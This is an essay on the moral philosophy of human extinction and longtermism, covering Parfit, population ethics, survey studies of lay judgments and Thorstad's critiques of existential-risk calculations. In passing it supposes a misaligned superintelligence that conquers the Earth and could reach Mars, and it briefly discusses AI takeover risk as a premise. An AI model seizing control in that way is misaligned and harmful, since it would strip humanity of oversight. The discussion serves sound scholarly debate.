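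In 82% of the pairs about existential risk, the same person could not consistently hold both conclusions, compared with 37% for AI's effects on jobs and 26% for its effects on human relationships. The disagreements about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Values and definitions mattered much more in the debate about relationships, where people could agree that an AI companion had reduced someone's loneliness but disagree about whether this was real companionship.

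LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do at present. They disagree about how quickly it will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects a long contest in which new dangers lead to new defences. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing the most complex program in history without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century or more.

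This kind of disagreement has persisted, although it should be easier to resolve than one about values because evidence can change a forecast. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project that brought small groups of opposing experts together for months but did little to bring their views closer. People are getting some of the evidence as they see how fast AI improves. But humanity would have to lose control of a superintelligence to learn from experience whether it could recover.

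Koçak and colleagues' method may also understate the role of values. About three-quarters of the conclusions in their collection rested on at least one unstated premise, which the language models had to infer. Speakers left value judgements unstated more often than any other kind of premise. Two people who both call extinction unacceptable may still disagree about how much worse it would be than a disaster that killed nearly everyone.

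## Whether losing later generations is worse than the deaths of everyone alive

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

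With today's population of about eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill everyone, or 80 million more. If only deaths mattered, the difference between peace and the first war would be 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit disagreed because the 80 million survivors of the first war could have descendants. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's whole possible history were compressed into a day, its history so far would take up less than a second.

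Classical utilitarians could agree with him because of all the happiness that later generations would have had. So could people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, since they expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries.

### The argument from the total view

The utilitarian case rests on the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. Applied to Parfit's wars, it has five premises:

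1. If humanity survives, a very large number of people will live in the future.
2. Their lives will be worth living overall.
3. An extra life worth living makes the world better, if nobody else is worse off.
4. The value of such lives adds up without limit, and does not depend on when people live.
5. After a war that killed 99% of people, the survivors would eventually rebuild.

Let D be the welfare that victims lose by dying early, and F the welfare of later generations. The two differences are then

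from peace to 99% dead: D(first 99%) + F(peace) − F(recovery)

from 99% to 100% dead: D(last 1%) + F(recovery)

To illustrate, we can measure welfare in average lifetimes and assume that each victim loses half a lifetime. We can also assume that 1,000 billion people would live after us if there were peace, and 900 billion if humanity had to recover from the first war. The first difference is then about 4 + 100 = 104 billion lifetimes and the second is about 900 billion, so the total view supports Parfit. But his conclusion depends heavily on the fifth premise, because if the survivors never rebuilt and had only 10 billion descendants, the first difference would be about 994 billion and the second only 10 billion.

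By the same figures, killing all eight billion people alive would take 4 billion lifetimes from them, while the loss of later generations would be 250 times as great. Even a short future would make the second loss greater, since at the present rate of about 130 million births a year, 4 billion more people would be born in only about thirty years.

The second premise is a forecast that could be wrong. On the total view, extinction would be an improvement if most future lives were miserable. The philosopher Owen Clifton raises a different problem in a paper whose abstract is on the Queen's University website. A dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, for example because it had far more people. On the total view, losing the dystopia would then be worse, although most people would think it much more important to save the utopia.

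### The repugnant conclusion

Clifton's problem is related to the best-known objection to the total view. Imagine a world, A, in which ten billion people have excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100. World B has twice as many people, each with a welfare of 76. The totals are 1,000 billion and 1,520 billion, so B is better on the total view. Repeating this step leads to a world, Z, with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If Z has two trillion people, each with a welfare of 1, its total is 2,000 billion, twice that of A.

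Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and thought it a reason to reject the total view. *Parfit's Puzzle* (Kitcher, 2000) traces the problem to calculating a world's value simply by adding up whatever makes its people's lives worth living. Some philosophers accept the conclusion, arguing that people are bad at imagining very large numbers or that a life barely worth living is better than it sounds.

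People can also reject the total view and still agree with Parfit about the two wars. He discusses a view on which extra happiness in any one period has value only up to a limit, which the world's present population has already reached. Moving from A to Z would then add no value to make up for the lower quality of life. Extinction would still be terrible, because it would leave every later period with no happiness.

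This view has a strange implication of its own, which Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion. If the value of happiness in any one period is limited but the badness of suffering is not, then a vast and flourishing population living at the same time could be bad overall because one person in every ten billion was wretched. Yet if the same people lived ten billion at a time, over many centuries, the outcome would be very good.

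Another option is to rank outcomes by average welfare. This also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it implies that a history in which Adam and Eve had wonderful lives and no children would be better than one in which millions of people had lives almost as good. It also implies that extinction would be an improvement whenever later lives would have lowered the average.

The Repugnant Conclusion is a strong objection to adding up the value of lives without limit, but a much weaker objection to the claim that extinction is far worse than a disaster from which humanity recovers.

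### Making people happy and making happy people

The person-affecting answer is to reject the third premise. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, a war that killed everyone would be terrible for its eight billion victims, but the absence of later generations would be no further loss.

Few people are equally neutral about creating *unhappy* people. Most think a couple have a strong reason not to conceive a child who would suffer terribly throughout a short life, but they don't think the prospect of a happy child gives the couple a duty to conceive. Philosophers call this difference the *asymmetry*.

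One explanation is that if the couple have the miserable child, someone exists who can complain about it, whereas no one exists to complain if they don't have the happy child. But defenders of the person-affecting view usually say that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing, because a person who never exists has no level of welfare to compare. That reasoning makes it hard to see how existing could be worse for the miserable child.

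The asymmetry has a more serious problem when applied to extinction, because it seems neutral about later generations but can imply that preventing them would be better. Suppose that of 1,000 billion later people, 999 billion would be happy and one billion miserable. If the miserable lives count against continuing the species and the happy ones do not count in its favour, extinction would be better, leaving aside its effects on people alive now. The same would be true if only one of the later people were miserable.

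Some defenders reply that happy lives can offset miserable ones but do not in themselves make the world better. This lets them avoid recommending extinction, but they must then explain why a happy life matters only when there is a miserable one to offset.

### Which people count

Person-affecting views differ over whose interests to consider. The narrowest counts only people who exist at the time of the decision. Another counts everyone who will exist whatever anyone decides, including people not yet conceived.

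In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands of people. The same people would have been born if he had checked it. The narrowest view excludes them because none of them existed when he made his choice. The second view includes them, which seems clearly right.

The two views give almost the same answer about extinction. If everyone might die this year, no one born in later years exists in every possible outcome, so the second view counts only people alive now and any children certain to be born before the disaster. Both views imply that the war that kills 99% of people does nearly as much harm as one that kills everyone. They can also favour developing AI faster, if that would save enough people alive now.

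A less strict version gives later people some weight, but less than people who already exist. If each later life counts for 1% as much, the 1,000 billion later lives in the illustration above would count as 10 billion, more than the 4 billion lifetimes that people alive now would lose. At 0.1%, they would count as 1 billion, which is less than that loss. Someone can therefore care much more about people alive now and still think that losing later generations would be worse, depending on the discount and the number of later lives.

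The widest version says that creating a person with a good life benefits that person. Parfit points out that this makes the total view person-affecting. The best outcome is still the one with the greatest sum, but the sum is now of benefits to people. This still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, because each person in Z receives a tiny benefit and Z has enough people to make the total larger.

### The non-identity problem

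Any view that counts only harm to particular people has trouble with choices that affect who will be born. In one of Parfit's cases, a community chooses between two energy policies. The Risky Policy makes life somewhat better for the next century but involves burying nuclear waste where an earthquake may one day release it. Centuries later an earthquake does, and the radiation gives thousands of people a disease that has no effects until it kills them at about forty.

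Energy policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. After several centuries, nobody alive under the Risky Policy would have existed under the safe one. Suppose the Risky Policy's victims have forty good years, while the different people born under the safe policy would have had eighty. Because the victims' lives were worth living and they would not have existed under the safe policy, the choice was not worse for them or for anyone else, although it is natural to say that it harmed them.

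Hardly anyone concludes that the Risky Policy was fine. The problem also arises for real decisions. Jeff McMahan discusses carbon emissions, which could cause billions of people to suffer and die early a century from now. He thinks no sane person doubts that we have moral reasons not to cause this, but those reasons are hard to explain if the policies that produce the emissions also determine who those people are.

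Parfit argued that the problem leaves defenders of person-affecting views with a dilemma. If they hold that creating someone cannot benefit that person, they cannot explain what is wrong with the Risky Policy. If they hold that it can, they must accept the total view in its person-affecting form, along with the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view avoids both problems, but Parfit rejected it for other reasons. He hoped that someone would find a better theory, which he called Theory X, and admitted that he had not found it himself.

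This is a strong objection to the claim that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, but it does not show that extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive. The same number of people might live under either energy policy, so someone could believe that future people should have good lives *if they exist* and still see no reason to bring them into existence.

### Reasons that do not depend on adding up lives

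Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think extinction would be a tragedy, but fewer agree on why. Some of the most discussed explanations don't depend on the number of happy people.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another example, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler expected that many people in these situations would lose interest in much of what they do. Starting research on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop would have little point, and even writing a history book might seem less worthwhile. He concluded that people's own projects depend on others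 living after them, in some ways more than on their own survival, since people know they will die and usually find their work worthwhile anyway.

Some activities would keep their point, such as relieving a patient's pain or enjoying a meal with friends. People also know that humanity will end eventually, and this seldom bothers them. Scheffler discusses the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. The scene is funny because the end is so far away. Perhaps people's projects need only a few more generations to have a point, rather than the billion years that matter so much to Parfit.

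This argument is also limited in what it can show. The loss of meaning would be a loss to people alive now, so it could hardly be worse for them than losing their lives. A sudden extinction that nobody expected would not make anyone's work feel pointless beforehand. But Scheffler also thinks that people care about humanity's survival for its own sake, and this concern is not limited in the same way.

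Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, develops that second idea by contrasting two possible reasons to ensure that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to that value is to sustain humanity. Similarly, someone who values tigers wants the species to continue, but doesn't necessarily want as many tigers as the planet can hold.

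Frick's theory explains why killing the last 1% might be especially bad: it would end humanity, whereas a war that killed 99% of people would not. This explanation doesn't lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. But the theory lacks a way to compare the value of humanity with the lives of its members. A medieval cathedral may be irreplaceable, but few people would let a thousand strangers die to save it. To agree with Parfit, Frick would have to say that the survival of humanity matters more than the lives of 7.92 billion people.

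It is also unclear what has to survive. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways without agreeing on its meaning.

Finneron-Burns takes a more sceptical position in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2020). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
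- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause people who already exist to suffer pain or death.
- It would cause psychological traumas.

Finneron-Burns assesses them using *contractualism*, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, the only objections that count are those an individual could make on their own behalf. She concludes that the last two reasons are admissible and the first two are not. People who never exist cannot object, and the loss of civilisation matters under contractualism only through its effects on particular people.

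Contractualism, though, is a theory of which acts are wrong, not of which outcomes are worse. Someone could accept her conclusion that preventing future lives wrongs nobody and still think a world without people would be a great loss.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Frick (2017) and Finneron-Burns (2017) both assume that people cannot be harmed by never existing. If that assumption is wrong, possible people might have a complaint. But the complaint would be hard to limit to extinction, since every couple who stopped at two children would also seem to be harming the third child they could have had.

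### Extinction by voluntary childlessness

In Parfit's wars, early deaths and the loss of later generations occur together. The earlier example, in which everyone lives to ninety and nobody has any more children, makes the second loss easier to judge on its own. Suppose everyone chooses this freely, machines look after the last old people, and nobody feels lonely or regrets the decision.

The table compares this with a sudden massacre, using the earlier figures of 1,000 billion later lives and 4 billion lifetimes lost by people alive now.

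| View | Everyone chooses to have no children | Someone kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Loss of 1,000 billion lifetimes | Loss of 1,004 billion lifetimes |
| Only people alive now count | No loss | Loss of 4 billion lifetimes |
| Scheffler's argument from people's projects | A loss if people find less point in their lives | Projects are cut short, and people lose their lives |
| Frick's argument from final value | Humanity's value is lost | Humanity's value is lost, and people lose their lives |
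| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | Not wrong, if nobody suffers from it | Wrong, because of what it does to the victims |

On the total view, the peaceful ending is 99.6% as bad as the massacre, which many people will find hard to believe. A defender can reply that the total view only ranks outcomes, and that murder violates people's rights while declining to have children does not. This is a good answer to the charge that the view equates childless couples with murderers, but the two outcomes are still almost equally bad on that view.

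The narrowest person-affecting view has the opposite problem, since it implies that nothing is lost when the last person dies. People who reject that implication might be responding to the final value of humanity, as Frick would say. They might also be failing to imagine the example properly, because a world in which nobody minds is hard to picture. Real people would probably disagree about the decision, and some would be lonely and sad at the end.

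### How people judge extinction in experiments

Parfit predicted, without testing it, that most people would disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with samples of the British and American public, Oxford students, and people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

Schubert and colleagues asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80% rather than Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

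They randomly gave some participants one of four other versions of the question. One version replaced people with zebras, and another had the catastrophe make people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone died. In the last, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it survived. The table shows the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

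| Version of the question | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
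| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most people judged as Parfit said they would, but the reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with his own view, and a clear majority agreed when told that the future would be wonderful. Schubert and colleagues infer that people usually focus on the immediate victims and neglect what happens later. The sterility version is weaker evidence for this, because its effect was not statistically significant in the American sample. It also differs from voluntary childlessness, since people who want children would suffer from becoming sterile.

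The percentages leave out anyone who did not give the expected ranking. In the British sample, 97 of the 248 people who saw the reminder found extinction uniquely bad, which is 39% of the whole group, compared with 50% of those who gave the expected ranking. Besides drawing attention to the future, the reminder told participants that humanity could recover, which some of those who saw the plain question may have doubted. The earlier calculation showed that whether humanity recovers can reverse the answer even on the total view.

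The results also don't show that people accept the total view once they think about the future. In the version with the happy future, participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so they might have been responding to that loss. In a separate study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral midpoint and to Narveson's position. People who gave higher answers were somewhat more likely to think that extinction would be bad.

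*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed part of these findings. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said extinction within the next century would be bad, compared with 78% in the earlier American study. On average, participants thought painless extinction would be bad and painful extinction worse. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The study did not repeat the comparison between killing 80% of people and killing everyone.

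People did not rank preventing extinction first, even though they thought extinction was very bad. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when Coleman and colleagues asked another sample to rank eight issues, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In an experiment with 568 Americans, participants who received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying an event's probability by the size of its consequences gave extinction no more priority than the others did. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may care more about relieving suffering now than about safeguarding the future, but they did not test this explanation closely.

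## How the size of the future enters the calculation

The comparison between a massacre and voluntary childlessness assumed that 1,000 billion people would live after us. Researchers who study existential risk often use far larger numbers, and some conclude that preventing existential catastrophe matters more than almost anything else people could do. Their argument works only if later lives count for their own sake, as they do on the total view, and it also depends on how long humanity is likely to last.

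### How many people could live in the future

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom began with an estimate meant to be conservative. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for about 100 years, the number of future lives is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years / 100 years per life = 10¹⁶

or ten million billion.

The number of possible future people is far larger if people settle other star systems. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once, and far more if they existed as computer programs. Bostrom assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a brain takes 10¹⁷, which gives 10²⁵ simulated people per star and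 10³⁸ in the supercluster. In 2013 he used a figure of 10⁵² simulated lives for all of the universe that people could eventually reach.

These figures describe how many lives the available resources could support, and the largest assume that a computer program can be conscious. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, think the leading theories of mind support this assumption. Their own estimates run from 10¹⁴ lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way.

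Nobody knows which of these futures is likely, but the largest ones account for most of the expected number of future lives. If there is even a 0.01% chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way and live 10³⁶ lives, that possibility alone adds 10³² to the expected number. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it.

### Bostrom's rule and strong longtermism

Bostrom used his smallest estimate to work out the value of reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in 100 million:

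10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

On this calculation, a reduction in risk far too small to measure does as much good as saving 100 million people. He then gave the estimate of 10⁵² lives a 1% chance of being right, and said that lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives. The correct result from his figures is 10³⁰, which is ten billion times larger, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion because the size of the future dominates the argument.

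Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is meant for people acting out of impartial concern for humanity, and Bostrom accepts that there are other moral aims. He distinguishes it from the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Since people can never eliminate the risk of extinction, following that rule would mean assuming that the end is coming and enjoying themselves.

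Greaves and MacAskill defend *strong longtermism*, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which begins about a century from now. They claim that in the most important decisions people face, such as how a society should spend its money, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. They also claim that these options do much more good in the far future than in the near future.

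They use bednets as a benchmark for what money can do in the near future. Bednets treated with insecticide save a life from malaria for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper compares this with searching for dangerous asteroids. Suppose a search costing $1.2 billion, or 12 million times $100, lowers the risk of extinction by one in 300 billion. If the future would otherwise contain 10²⁴ lives, each $100 saves

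10²⁴ / (3 × 10¹¹) / (1.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300,000

lives in expectation, or about 12 million times as many as bednets.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people *ought* to act on such comparisons, but someone could agree that asteroid searches do more good and still think that governments have stronger duties to their own citizens. The comparison also doesn't settle how much to spend. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, says that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. Spending the next $100 on asteroid detection might do the most good even if spending the next $100 billion on it would not.

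### Why a high risk can leave little at stake

Surviving this century does not guarantee surviving the next ten million. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) examines what follows from this, using a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

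v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four times as much as one century. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, but cannot affect the risk in later centuries. They gain

v(1 − (1 − f)r)/r − v(1 − r)/r = fv

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on the size of the risk. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of surviving this century by ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries (this one and an expected four more), so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but survival is then worth fifty centuries, so the gain is also half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain no more than v, the value of one century.

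The result is very different from Bostrom's. With a billion people in each century and a constant risk of 20%, lowering this century's risk by one millionth of a percentage point would gain

10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹ = 50

lives, rather than 100 million. Bostrom's figure would be right if the same effort secured the whole billion years. But Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out how much that would take. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in every century. Ord puts this century's risk at one in six. Present generations have little control over what people will do a million years from now, and no way to punish them for taking risks.

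The model is crude, and later centuries might be worth more than this one because they have more people or better lives. Let v be the value of the present century and r the risk per century. If the nth century is worth n times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains fv/r. If it is worth n² times as much, the gain is fv(2 − r)/r². At a risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain 0.5v in the first case and 4.5v in the second. At 0.2%, the gains would be 50v and 49,950v. Growth in value can therefore make the stakes very large again, but mostly for people who think the risk is already low. If every century were worth the same, cutting the risk by a tenth in *every* century would gain only about 0.56v from a starting risk of 20%.

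Thorstad accepts that work to reduce existential risk could still be quite valuable. If a century contains about eight billion lives, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 800 million of them. He disputes the claim that the value is astronomical, which he thinks is hardest to defend for people who believe the risk is very high.

### The time of perils

Very large stakes return if the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. This is the *time of perils* hypothesis, a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, s. Once humanity reaches safety, the rest of its future is worth V = v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains

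fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. The table gives the total for a measure that cuts a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century once the danger is over | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
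|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the risk fell to one in a million after two centuries, the gain would be about 16,000v. But the gain is this large only if the danger ends soon. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. The second is almost certain to die within the year whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

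Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country does. That might give it up to seven times as much reason to reduce the risk, but the hypothesis needs a much larger change. Other writers hope that settling space will protect humanity. Living on separate planets would help against asteroids, but Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000 per century, and a misaligned superintelligence that had conquered the Earth could probably reach Mars.

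Thorstad takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument most seriously. Aschenbrenner used an economic model to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less need for extra consumption. Many countries cleaned up their air and rivers for similar reasons. Thorstad replies that the largest risks come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Countries also have an incentive to leave the expense of safety to others.

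### Whether AI could end the danger

One argument for the hypothesis is that AI itself might end the time of perils, but *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside. Bostrom has suggested that a single power, perhaps helped by a superintelligence, could manage every existential risk. It might detect engineered viruses early, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. MacAskill's account of lock-in describes how such an arrangement could last for a very long time.

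This version deserves to be taken seriously because many researchers think that much of the present risk comes from building the first superintelligence, which people will do only once. If they kept control of it, that danger might largely disappear, and the overall risk would fall.

However, a superintelligence might invent new weapons faster than anyone could defend against them. If many companies and countries had their own superintelligence, each would be another chance for something to go wrong. Giving one power control over everything would avoid this problem, but it could produce the permanent dictatorship that Greaves describes.

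Nobody can say how likely AI is to make humanity safe, but the calculation doesn't require certainty. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability that humans will survive for a billion years. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, but gives a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth

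0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 16,000v ≈ 160v

Almost all of this comes from a theory that the person considers unlikely. Thorstad's model is therefore a strong objection to people who assume that the risk is high and will stay high, but a weaker one to people who are unsure.

### Other dangers and falling birth rates

Preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow it. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Under one of their models, each year of life saved would cost between $31 and $1,600. Thorstad recalculated this cost assuming a 20% chance of human extinction every century, mostly from other causes, and got $12,500 to $625,000. When he also assumed that the spending would reduce the risk only in this century, the range rose to $60,000 to $3.1 million. He estimates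 that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The same correction applies to AI, since avoiding a takeover would do little for later generations if an engineered virus killed everyone fifty years afterwards.

Thorstad's other correction is for how many people will want to have children. Bostrom's estimates depend on how many people a place could support, but birth rates have fallen in rich countries that could easily support more people. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs. That is several hundred thousand times fewer than 10¹⁶. Under the earlier assumptions, sudden extinction would take 4 billion lifetimes from people alive now. The number of future births is still several times larger, so on the total view,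 losing later generations would still be worse.

Groups that have large families might eventually make up most of the population and raise the birth rate again. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling even in those groups, and that many children do not copy their parents. Both sides extrapolate over centuries from a change that is only a few generations old. Digital minds might also behave differently from humans, because someone could copy them quickly or program them to expand. Thorstad agrees that low human birth rates make the future of digital minds more important.

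How fast the population grows affects the calculation even if people settle other star systems. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending on humanity's survival with spending on health, assuming that people will spread from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, spending on survival does more good if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad instead assumed that settlers would spend about a thousand years filling each new planet before moving on, and the threshold fell to about 0.15%.

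### Discounting for time alone

Someone can also avoid very large stakes by counting later welfare for less. Economists often discount future benefits because people may be richer by then, or may not live to receive them. *Pure time preference* is different, because it gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. At 1% a year, a life 500 years from now counts for

1 / 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1/145

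as much as a similar life today. If population and welfare stayed the same forever, the whole of the future would be worth only 1/0.01 = 100 times as much as a single year.

Many philosophers think discounting future lives is hard to justify, since pain hurts just as much in one century as in another. If a discount of 1% a year were correct, someone in 1526 should have counted the life of a person alive now as 1/145 of a neighbour's life. In Parfit's example of the lazy technician, each death from the leak two centuries later would count for about a seventh as much as a death today.

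A more promising defence appeals to partiality. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps people may likewise care more about those closer to them in time. But concern for family and friends doesn't fall by a fixed percentage every year. Partiality also seems better at explaining why people need not sacrifice everything for strangers than at showing that strangers' deaths are less bad.

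Thorstad suggests that opponents of longtermism may not need to assume pure time preference. A constant risk of extinction also makes distant benefits count for less, because people may not be there to enjoy them, without implying that later people matter less. This effect depends heavily on the size of the risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses a figure of 0.1% a year from the economist Nicholas Stern, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than one in 20,000, but at 0.01% it is 37%. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should put the chance at about 18%, which is what a constant risk of 0.017% a year would give. Over long periods, the lower risk estimate therefore has much more influence on the average.

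### Tiny probabilities and unforeseeable effects

Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or take a one-in-10³⁰ chance of making 10⁴⁰ good lives possible. The gamble has an expected value of 10¹⁰ lives, so maximising expected value means taking it and letting the million people die, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on how people should treat very small probabilities.

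One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold. However, a large risk can be made up of many small ones. If a million factories each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, every owner could ignore the danger, but there would be about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Another response is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be, so that no outcome is good enough to justify the gamble.

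The worry about tiny probabilities applies more to some decisions about AI than to others. If the risk is around 10% and governments acting together could reduce it by one percentage point, they would have a one in a hundred chance of making the difference. A person deciding where to give $100 might have only a one in a trillion chance. But a voter in a large election also has a tiny chance of changing the result, and many people think voting is still worthwhile because so much depends on the outcome.

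A separate problem is that nobody can foresee most of an action's distant effects. Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might run over the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent. Similarly, a law that slows down one country's AI companies might prevent a disaster or let a less careful country take the lead.

Longtermists reply that the effects of extinction are unusually predictable because extinction is permanent. People can have a reason to keep later generations possible without knowing what those generations will do, provided the future is likely to be good overall. Thorstad answers that if earlier calculations missed three important factors, newer ones have probably missed others. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't favour bednets on the total view. Saving a child from malaria will also affect who lives centuries from now, and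 Greaves and MacAskill leave those effects out of their comparison.

### Making the future better if humanity survives

Humanity might survive and still achieve only a small part of what it could. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that people who care about the long term have concentrated too much on avoiding futures that are worth almost nothing. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as

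S × F

S, for "Surviving", is the probability of avoiding a nearly total loss of value this century. F, for "Flourishing", is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss.

In an invented example, the best possible future is worth 100, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future's average value if humanity survives, F, is 10. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Making survival certain would raise it to 10, as would raising F to 12.5. Raising F to 100 would increase the expected value to 80. MacAskill thinks that flourishing, or raising F, is a larger and more neglected problem than survival but probably harder to do anything about, and concludes that the two have roughly comparable priority.

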